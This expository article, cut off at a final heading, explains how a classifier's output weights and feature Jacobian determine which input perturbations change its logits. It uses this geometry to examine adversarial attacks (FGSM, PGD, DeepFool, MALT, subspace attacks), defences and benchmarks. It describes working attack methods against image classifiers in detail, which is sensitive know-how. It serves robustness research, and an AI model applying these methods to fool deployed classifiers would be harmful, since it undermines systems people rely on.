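# How a classifier's last-layer weights determine which input changes affect its logits, and how adversarial defences use this

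## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and how defences are tested

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one of K class names. In a neural classifier this function is a long composition of simple steps. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a feedforward network as a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with a nonlinear function between neighbours, and the chain ends in an affine map. It helps to cut the network just before that last map. Everything in front of the cut forms the feature map, which turns the input x into a vector h of d numbers, the features. The last map then computes

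z = Wh + b

where W is a matrix with K rows and d columns, the output weights, and b holds K constants. The entry z_k is the logit, or score, of class k. It equals the dot product of h with the row w_k, plus b_k. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit wins. The gap between that logit and the largest other one is the margin, and the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

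ResNet-50, a common convolutional network for the photo collection ImageNet, has d = 2048 features and K = 1000 classes, so W has about two million entries. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Much of the research on defences uses the smaller CIFAR-10 set, which has images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and ten classes, so W has only ten rows.

### Row space, null space and projection

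If the features change by a vector v, the logits change by Wv. The row space of W consists of all weighted sums of its rows, and the null space consists of all v with Wv = 0. A vector in the null space is perpendicular to every row, and therefore to the whole row space. The rank of W is the dimension of its row space. It cannot exceed K or d, and the null space has dimension d − rank(W).

With two features and a single weight row w = (3, 4), the row space is the line through the origin and the point (3, 4), and the null space is the line perpendicular to it through the origin. A perpendicular dropped from the tip of the feature change v = (5, 0) meets the row-space line at (1.8, 2.4), which is the orthogonal projection of v. The leftover part, (3.2, −2.4), lies along the null-space line. The score changes by w·v = 15, and the projected part alone gives the same change, 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 2.4 =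 15. A change along the null-space line has no effect on the score, however long it is.

In a network the size of ResNet-50, the last-layer weight matrix has a row space of at most 1,000 dimensions and a null space of at least 1,048. But an attacker changes pixels, and the feature map determines which changes in the features can result.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. The size of δ is measured with a norm and kept below a set limit. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual l-infinity limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which let every colour value change by up to eight or four of the 255 steps in an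 ordinary image file. A common l2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, but a perturbation that changes all 3,072 entries by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74. Because the limits differ this much, a robust accuracy can't be interpreted unless its norm and limit are reported with it.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be the class scores or just the predicted class. Most defences are presented as robust to white-box attacks, which are harder to defend against.

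*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of why such small changes are enough, using a linear score w·x over n input coordinates. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the score most moves every coordinate by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight. For a given m, this shift grows in proportion to n, while the perturbation's l-infinity size stays at ε.

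With CIFAR-10's input size and perturbation limit, the shift is about 96m, compared with 0.03m from changing a single coordinate. Random noise shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have equal magnitude, random signs typically shift the score by εm√n, which is about 1.7m here.

A logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when perturbations could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25. That limit is generous, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, and moved each coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation, and at ε = 0.1 it made a convolutional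 network misclassify 87.15% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images.

The argument is an incomplete explanation of adversarial examples. The clean score w·x is also a sum over n coordinates, so the margin may grow with n too, and high dimension alone does not determine whether the perturbation's effect grows faster than the margin. Later researchers have proposed other causes, including features that predict the label well but stop doing so after tiny changes to the input. The arithmetic is still correct, and a perturbation aligned with the weights changes the score far more than a random one of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that one perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all classes at once.

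### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The loss of a deep network curves, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Under an l-infinity limit, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here L is a loss that is high when the classifier is wrong about the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of L with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the step size α in the direction that raises L. Proj then clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel that began at 100/255 can end anywhere between 92/255 and 108/255. The attack usually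 starts from a random point inside the limit. For an l2 limit, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and Proj shortens the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε. "PGD-50" means PGD with 50 steps.

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. It looks for network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the network and E averages over the training data. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it for each batch, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made a cheap version practical with their one-step attack, mixing clean and perturbed digits equally. Error on fast-gradient-sign images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending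 on the kind of noise, which fits the cancellation argument. Those figures cover a one-step attack only.

Multi-step training takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as a regular one. Defences that work through the geometry of W are appealing partly because several of them are claimed to provide robustness with little extra computation.

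### Why a defence needs its own attack

PGD can fail on an image because no adversarial perturbation exists within the limit, or because one exists but the gradient does not lead to it. Researchers say a defence has obfuscated or masked gradients when it causes the second kind of failure without removing the adversarial perturbations. For example, a rounding step inside the network has zero derivative almost everywhere, and random components make the gradient noisy. Very large logits saturate the softmax, so the gradient of the cross-entropy can vanish in floating-point arithmetic even though the decision boundary has not moved.

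Attackers have standard ways to get useful gradients from a defended network. The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the network unchanged, but replaces a layer that lacks useful gradients with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. If the defence has random components, the attacker averages gradients over many draws. If the loss saturates, the attacker can replace it with one computed directly from the logits.

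An attack is adaptive when it chooses among such remedies to suit a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including one that fixed its output vectors in advance, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most fell to the level of a baseline without the defence. Nearly all of the original papers had already included an adaptive evaluation, but the defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what their own defence required of an attack.

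The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and close to plain gradient descent with a better loss. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that a loss be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can miss an adversarial example. They also concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In their view, a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation behind it, but they did not conclude that the ideas underlying the defences were worthless.

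### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test is still useful because it makes papers comparable. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four component attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when a defence multiplies all logits by a constant. The third attack searches for the nearest point across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients, so it can catch some cases of gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

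A network's measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast one-step method had 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues use a PGD test that takes 40 steps on a loss built from logits, and they put its usual difference from AutoAttack at about one percentage point. A PGD score therefore can't be converted into an AutoAttack score by subtracting a fixed amount. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where AutoAttack failed.

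RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by such scores. It excludes models with random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, to keep out masked gradients. It also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, which can be below the AutoAttack score. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations of the features around their mean, appeared to lift the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. But the modified model scored 73.10% against PGD with BPDA, slightly below the original. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused perturbations computed on the model it was based on.

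### Current best robust accuracies

Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model ranks first on RobustBench by best known accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The adversarially trained network with which Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised PGD training has 44.04% robust accuracy, and a network with standard training has 0.0% despite 94.78% clean accuracy.

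A defence that needs little compute and reports 80% at this limit under PGD alone would beat the record by six points, but given the history above, that score is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a real improvement. Accuracy under attack may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs to a plateau near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people also reach only about 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label.

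Averages are a fairer measure for ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of a conventionally trained network of the same or a closely related architecture. The table includes CIFAR-100, which has images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes.

| Data and size limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy against matched network |
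|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

On ImageNet, the highest published accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 4/255 appears to be 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy on a set of 5,000 images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report this result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, using a vision transformer with about a billion parameters and more than a billion training images from the web. Although they trained the model only against l-infinity perturbations, its accuracy was 70.4% at an l2 limit of 2 and 46.7% at an l1 limit of 75, which bounds the sum of the absolute changes.

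Ordinary robust ImageNet models score lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack scores from 42.2% to 62.3% for four of them at 4/255, on 1,000 images. The top score belongs to Swin-L, a transformer that Wang and colleagues list at 59.6% on their 5,000 images. The two figures seem to describe the same model. If so, the choice of test images probably accounts for most of the gap, and an improvement of two or three points on a small ImageNet sample is weak evidence of a better defence.

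## How the output weights select the input directions that change the logits

The class scores depend on the pixels through the feature map and the output weights W. To first order, the product of W and the feature map's matrix of derivatives determines which pixel changes can alter a score.

### From feature changes to input gradients

A feature change v changes the logits by exactly Wv, however large v is. The effect of an input change on the features has to be approximated, because the feature map is not linear. The feature Jacobian J at the input x is a d by n matrix, where n is the number of input coordinates. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes with input coordinate j. A small input change δ changes the features by about Jδ, and so the logits by about WJδ. Logit k changes by about w_k·(Jδ) = (Jᵀw_k)·δ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.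 The gradient of logit k with respect to the input is therefore Jᵀw_k.

Any δ is the sum of a part in the span of these K gradients and a part δ⊥ perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no first-order effect on any logit. To first order, it either leaves the features unchanged (Jδ⊥ = 0) or changes them only within the null space of W. On CIFAR-10, the ten gradients span at most 10 of the 3,072 input dimensions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the bound is 1,000 of 150,528, or less than 0.7%.

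### Why decisions depend on at most K − 1 directions

Adding the same constant a to every logit multiplies each exp(z_k) by exp(a), and softmax divides that factor out. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits. A feature change v changes the difference between logits c and k by (w_c − w_k)·v.

These weight differences can all be computed from the K − 1 vectors w_1 − w_K, w_2 − w_K, …, w_{K−1} − w_K, because w_c − w_k = (w_c − w_K) − (w_k − w_K). So the decision depends on at most K − 1 feature directions, and multiplying them by Jᵀ gives at most K − 1 input directions. A classifier with two classes has just one such direction at each input.

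The same restriction appears in the gradient that most attacks follow. Let t be the true class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log(Σ_j exp(z_j))

Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the true class. With y as the vector that has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y. The chain rule then gives

∇ₓL = JᵀWᵀ(p − y) = Σ_{k≠t} p_k Jᵀ(w_k − w_t)

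The second form holds because the entries of p − y sum to zero. It is a sum of class differences, each weighted by the current probability of the wrong class. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) uses the first form to explain what a gradient perturbation does when a network gives two classes similarly high probabilities. Then p − y has one large negative entry and one large positive entry, and the perturbation weakens the evidence for the true class and strengthens it for the other.

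The weights p_k in that sum add up to 1 − p_t, the total probability of error. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) also notes that this total appears to control the gradient's length. This is the saturation problem again. When a network gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, its loss gradient is tiny, even if the vectors Jᵀ(w_k − w_t) are as long as before.

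### A worked example with three classes

This example has three features, four input coordinates and no constants b. The weight rows are w_1 = (1, 0, 0), w_2 = (0, 1, 0) and w_3 = (−1, −1, 0). The feature map is h = Jx, where J is the 3 by 4 matrix with 1, 2 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because this map is linear, the first-order results are exact.

The input x = (2, 0.5, 1, 0) has features (2, 1, 10) and logits 2, 1 and −3, so the classifier picks class 1 with a margin of 1. Raising the third input coordinate by one unit raises the third feature by ten but changes no logit, because the third entry in every row of W is zero. Raising the fourth coordinate changes no feature, so the logits would stay the same whatever the weights in W were.

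The input gradients of the three logits are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, 0, 0). They span a plane, which matches the K − 1 bound. To reach a tie between classes 1 and 2, an attacker has to remove a gap of 1 along

Jᵀ(w_1 − w_2) = (1, −2, 0, 0)

This vector has length √5. The shortest change that closes the gap is (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0), which points the opposite way and has length 1/√5, or about 0.447. At the new input (1.8, 0.9, 1, 0), the features are (1.8, 1.8, 10) and the logits are 1.8, 1.8 and −3.6.

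The Jacobian matters here as much as the weights. The shortest feature change that makes the two classes' logits equal is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the input change that produces it is (−0.5, 0.25, 0, 0), with length 0.559. A feature change of (−0.2, 0.8, 0) also makes them equal. It is longer but requires a smaller input change, because the second feature responds twice as strongly to its pixel as the first does. A defence that increases the distance between classes in feature space therefore doesn't necessarily increase it in input space.

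The loss gradient points in nearly the same direction as the shortest change that produces a tie. The class probabilities at x are about 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. With class 1 as the true class, the formula above gives a gradient of about (−0.277, 0.525, 0, 0). Its nonzero entries have a ratio of 1 to 1.89 in size, compared with 1 to 2 for the shortest change. The ratios differ slightly because class 3 has a small probability and so contributes a little to the sum.

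### Projecting features onto the row space changes nothing

The component of the features in the null space of W has no effect on the logits. Deleting it before the last layer therefore leaves the classifier unchanged and does not make it harder to attack.

Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the row space of W. For any feature vector h, h − Ph lies in the null space of W, so WPh = Wh and therefore WP = W. A model that applies P to the features before W has the same logits as the original at every input, and therefore the same probabilities, decisions and loss. It also has the same input gradients, because Jᵀ(WP)ᵀ = JᵀWᵀ, so PGD takes the same steps against both models and finds the same adversarial perturbations.

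In the example, P sets the third feature to zero. The features (2, 1, 10) become (2, 1, 0), and the logits remain 2, 1 and −3.

The identity applies to a fixed W, but projecting h during training can change how W learns. An ordinary gradient update to W is a multiple of (p − y)hᵀ, so it adds a multiple of h to each row. This includes the component of h outside W's current row space, which lets the row space turn towards new features. If a defender projects h first, recomputes P at each step and treats it as a constant in the gradient calculation, every update stays inside the existing row space, so the row space can't turn. This would change the trained model, but it wouldn't obviously improve robustness.

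Projecting a trained model's features onto the row space of W leaves the logits unchanged, because WP = W, so it cannot be a defence by itself. A defence has to change W, change the feature map and so its Jacobian J, or use the ignored part of the features to reject suspicious inputs. Projecting onto a smaller subspace effectively changes W, since WP then differs from W, but it also discards information that the classifier was using. In the extreme case, blocking all K − 1 relevant input directions at x would stop small attacks there, but would also make the classifier's probabilities constant to first order around x.

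### Why a subspace chosen by the defender does not bind the attacker

The usual threat model limits only the size of the perturbation δ, so if a defender trains against perturbations in some subspace, the attacker can still use perturbations outside it. If the defender instead filters certain directions out of the input before it reaches the network, the filter becomes part of the network. A white-box attacker then differentiates through the filter and gets a gradient that lies in the directions it lets through.

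The attacker also gains little from projecting gradients onto the span of the vectors Jᵀw_k, because the gradients already lie there. This span is the row space of WJ, the Jacobian of the logits. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, prove that each gradient an iterative attack computes lies in this row space at the current point. They also show that the smallest first-order perturbation lies in the row space, whose dimension is at most the number of classes.

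That result does not imply that whole perturbations are confined to K dimensions. Under an l-infinity limit, PGD replaces the gradient with its signs, and the sign vector usually lies outside the span. This does not weaken the attack, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and the component outside the span does not change the logits to first order. The Jacobian also changes from step to step, so a 50-step attack on CIFAR-10 adds vectors from 50 different nine-dimensional spans.

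Liu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet and a set of bird photographs do not settle this either. They treated each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and measured how an attack changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were close to zero. When they rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values, the median l2 size of a successful attack rose from 2.27 to 2.44. These figures measure how simple each perturbation looks as an image. They don't show how many input directions the attacks use, because a single direction can look like noise and have full matrix rank, while many unrelated directions can each look like smooth stripes.

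### The first-order distance to a decision boundary

The calculation in the three-class example works for any differentiable classifier. Suppose it predicts class c at x. To first order, an input change δ produces a tie with class k when it lowers the gap z_c − z_k to zero, which requires Jᵀ(w_c − w_k)·δ = −(z_c − z_k). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so δ must have at least the length

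r_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖Jᵀ(w_c − w_k)‖

and it attains this length when it points directly against Jᵀ(w_c − w_k). The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest r_k over all rival classes. The numerator is how far the logits have to move, and the denominator is how fast they can move per unit of input change. In the example, r_2 is 1/2.236 = 0.447 and r_3 is 5/2.828 = 1.768, so class 2 is the nearest rival.

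The class with the nearest decision boundary may not have the second-largest logit. A class with a logit gap of 3 and a gradient difference of length 10 is at distance 3/10 = 0.3, closer than a class with a gap of 1 and a gradient difference of length 2, which is at distance 1/2 = 0.5.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack. The attack moves the input to the nearest boundary of the linearised classifier, then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the predicted class changes. A final 2% overshoot carries the input across the boundary. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average perturbation had a norm 0.19% that of the image, an order of magnitude smaller than the fast gradient sign method needed. The attack is greedy and may miss the nearest boundary, so the norms of its perturbations are upper bounds on the distance to that boundary.

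For other norms, only the denominator changes. Under an l-infinity limit, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the l1 norm of the gradient difference, which is the sum of its absolute entries. In the example this gives 1/3, so the attacker reaches a tie by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second, each by 1/3.

For networks with a nonlinear feature map, the formula only estimates the distance. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used it to predict, for each class, the perturbation size at which a network starts to err, and found the predictions valid for small perturbations. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that the distance is exact when the feature map is linear, and so can serve as a certificate. Certifying a nonlinear network requires a bound on how J can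 change.

### MALT: choosing target classes by first-order distance

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) tests whether these distances predict which class an attack can reach. AutoAttack's targeted components each target the nine wrong classes with the largest logits. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so the choice of targets matters. The paper's attack, MALT, takes the 100 wrong classes with the largest logits, computes r_k for each and targets the nine with the smallest values. It uses only one of AutoAttack's components, the self-tuning version of PGD with the loss built from logit differences.

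The costs are easy to count in forward and backward passes through the network:

| Attack | Backward passes | Forward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900 | 7,827 | 9,727 |

These are worst-case numbers for an image that resists every attack. In timed runs, MALT was 4.9 to 5.2 times faster than AutoAttack on five robust ImageNet models and 3.4 to 3.9 times faster on four CIFAR-100 models.

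MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack succeeded, and on a few more. On the ImageNet models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images out of 5,000. A Swin-L model, for instance, went from 59.90% to 59.84%. On two of the extra images that Melamed and colleagues show, MALT reached classes with only the 18th and 52nd largest logits. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were between 0 and 0.07 points. However, the researchers ran MALT five times per CIFAR-100 model and kept the best result, while they took AutoAttack's scores from the RobustBench website. The extra runs could explain these differences, which are at most seven images in 10,000.

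Much of MALT's speed advantage over AutoAttack comes from leaving out Square Attack, a gradient-free random search that accounts for more than half of AutoAttack's passes. Running the same PGD component on the nine largest logits would take 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. The first-order ranking lets MALT leave out the other attacks without losing anything, at least on these nine models. On a defence that masks its gradients, the ranking would use bad gradients, and there would be no random search to catch the failure.

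The results support using the formula to rank classes. Successful attacks were more concentrated at the top of MALT's ranking than at the top of the ranking by logits, and ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not change Swin-L's score of 59.84%. The results are weaker evidence that r_k is accurate as a distance, because the lemma behind the ranking is for l2 perturbations, while the tests used l-infinity limits, which call for an l1 norm in the denominator.

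### The relevant directions move with the input

J depends on x, so the span of the vectors Jᵀw_k does too. W and its null space are the same for every image, but the set of input changes that J maps into this null space varies with x. A perturbation that has no first-order effect on the logits at x can start to change them as it moves the input further from x.

Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes within the usual l-infinity limits, at 100 equally spaced points along a path. They divided the length of the change in the gradient by the length of the original gradient. This ratio stayed very small along random directions. It became larger along the gradient itself because small deviations accumulated. The average ratio was nearly the same for a CIFAR-100 model and an ImageNet model, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many coordinates.

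The researchers read this as evidence that networks are almost linear at the scale of adversarial perturbations. But their formal definition requires the ratio to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows, and a ratio that stays level across two models does not show that. Their theorem applies only to two-layer networks with smooth activations and data on a low-dimensional linear subspace, and only to directions perpendicular to that subspace.

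*Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) describes the same movement geometrically, using the Fisher information metric to measure an input change δ. For a softmax classifier, the squared length of δ under this metric is the variance of the K first-order logit changes in WJδ, with each class weighted by its probability. This variance is zero exactly when all logits change by the same amount, which means δ is perpendicular to all the vectors Jᵀ(w_c − w_k).

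Under some conditions, these ignored directions together form surfaces along which the network's output is constant. The surfaces generally curve, so a straight step that starts along one soon leaves it. The directions perpendicular to the surfaces also turn, so an attacker may do better by changing direction partway. Tron and colleagues compared an attack that takes one straight step in the most sensitive direction with one that splits the same l2 budget into two steps and corrects the second for curvature. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the two-step attack fooled the network more often at every budget.

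The relevant input directions can change as an image is perturbed. This is a minor problem for PGD, because it computes a new gradient at every step. It is more serious for a defence that computes a subspace once, from clean images, and assumes that the subspace still contains the relevant directions at a perturbed image.

### How many input directions an attacker needs

Attacks restricted to a few random directions work much better than one might expect if only K − 1 directions matter at each input. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) drew a new random subspace for each image and ran a 16-step PGD attack inside it. In most experiments, the subspace was spanned by a random subset of input coordinates. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images,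 all with standard training.

Attack success dropped sharply only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input dimensions. The success rate is the share of perturbed images that the network gets wrong, including those it got wrong before they were perturbed. The ResNet-50 classified 72.84% of clean images correctly, so its success curves start at about 27%.

The size limit ε and the subspace dimension m turned out to act together. For a limit on the l_p norm with p above 1, success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

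ε · (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For l-infinity limits q is 1, and for l2 limits q is 2. An attacker who loses some of the coordinates can therefore make up for it with a larger budget, by the following factors:

| Share of coordinates available | Budget factor, l-infinity | Budget factor, l2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |

This scaling follows from the boundary-distance formula. When the attacker can only use a subspace, the gradient difference in the denominator is replaced by its projection onto that subspace. In the three-class example, an attacker limited to the second input coordinate needs a change of 0.5 instead of 0.447, and an attacker limited to the third and fourth coordinates can never produce a tie. A random choice of m of the n coordinates contains, on average, m/n of the sum of the gradient entries' q-th powers, and taking the q-th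 root gives the scaling factor. Godfrey and colleagues derived the law for a linear classifier with two classes, and the deep networks followed it closely, which is decent evidence that first-order geometry governs these attacks. The law does not hold in the same form for l1 limits, where the largest gradient entry determines the distance.

The 10% threshold may not hold for other networks or perturbation limits. Ordinary networks have decision boundaries so close to their inputs that an attacker can lose most of the perturbation budget and still succeed. With a robust network and a tight limit, success would probably start to fall after a much smaller loss.

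In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) studied what makes a subspace useful to an attacker. For a two-class classifier, they measure the length of the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, the attacker makes no first-order progress. In an n-dimensional input space, projecting onto a uniformly random m-dimensional subspace leaves about √(m/n) of the gradient's length. For an ImageNet-sized input and 999 random dimensions, this is about 8%, so the first-order l2 distance to a given boundary becomes about 12 times as long. The 999-dimensional subspace spanned by the vectors Jᵀ(w_c − w_k) contains the whole gradient, so projecting onto it loses none of the length.

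Their theorems use this to give lower bounds on the share of inputs that an attacker can move across the boundary. The bound is high when many inputs have a short first-order distance, the subspace keeps much of the gradient for most inputs, and the gradient does not change too quickly. In experiments with two-layer networks on simulated data and a convolutional network that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, one-step attacks in random subspaces always succeeded at least as often as the lower bound.

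The theorems also cover subspaces built from the gradients of many inputs. An attacker collects gradient directions at a sample of images, computes their covariance matrix and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions that the gradients share most. Dohmatob and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples. In each model they tested, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others. When they added its eigenvector to unseen images, the rate at which the networks were fooled rose quickly with the perturbation size. So the relevant directions vary from image to image, but in these small two-class problems they shared a large component. With 1,000 classes there are many more differences w_c − w_k, and a single shared direction would probably cover them less well.

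Attackers can estimate useful directions without access to the model, so a defender cannot hide them by keeping the weights secret. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on gradients from a different model and different images. They used it to supply the random directions for HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, this reduced the median l2 size of a successful perturbation from 1.63 to 1.07 and accuracy at an l2 limit of 2 from 39% to about 20%.

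### Near-zero singular values and large vocabularies

A direction in feature space is either in the null space of W or outside it, but in practice it matters how strongly the logits respond. The singular value decomposition of W measures this. It gives perpendicular unit directions in feature space, each with a singular value equal to the length of the change in the logits caused by a unit step in that direction. The directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. A direction with a singular value of 0.001 is outside the null space, although the logits hardly respond to it.

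Whether such a direction is harmless also depends on J. Suppose that w_1 in the three-class example were (1, 0, 0.1) instead of (1, 0, 0). The third feature would then have only a tenth of the first feature's influence on logit 1. But the feature map multiplies the third pixel by ten, so changing that pixel would change logit 1 exactly as much as changing the first pixel by the same amount. The singular values of the product WJ determine how much an attacker can change the logits, so a defender who looks only at W can miss a feature direction that has little weight in W but is amplified by the feature map.

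When there are more classes than features, W usually has full column rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector. For example, the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet maps 512 features to 1,000 logits. The ratio of classes to features is much larger in language models, because each token in the vocabulary (a word or word fragment) is a class. GPT-2's output matrix maps 768 features to 50,257 logits.

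Even so, a matrix of this shape can have directions that barely affect the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2's output matrix drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen such directions. It calls them an effective null space, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses the same kind of cut-off to find one in several other language models. Choosing the cut-off requires judging where the drop begins. Certain neurons in GPT-2 write almost exclusively into these directions, so the model seems to have learned to use them. Because the network's final normalisation step then rescales the whole feature vector, these neurons can change the model's confidence without adding to any logit directly.

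When there are more classes (K) than features (d), the product Wv can reach only a subspace of at most d dimensions in the K-dimensional logit space. Wᵀ removes any part of the logit gradient p − y that lies outside this subspace. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured this loss in five families of language models and found that the removed part has 95% to 99% of the gradient's length. The removed and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part typically has between 10% and 30% of the original length.

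Godey and Artzi argue that this compression slows training. They trained models with about two billion parameters, restricting the output matrix to a different rank in each. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times sooner. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, confirms the compression but disputes the conclusion, because a low-rank output matrix also limits which predictions the model can make. Godey and Artzi's experiment mixes these two effects. Murugan separated them in a much smaller model, with 2.26 million parameters. Halving only the rank of the gradient that flows back raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the output matrix raised it by 0.180.

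The dispute is about training and does not affect attacks on a finished model. No feature change can move the logits in the removed directions, so the attacker's gradient JᵀWᵀ(p − y) is still the exact gradient of the loss.

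## Feature and input changes that the classifier ignores

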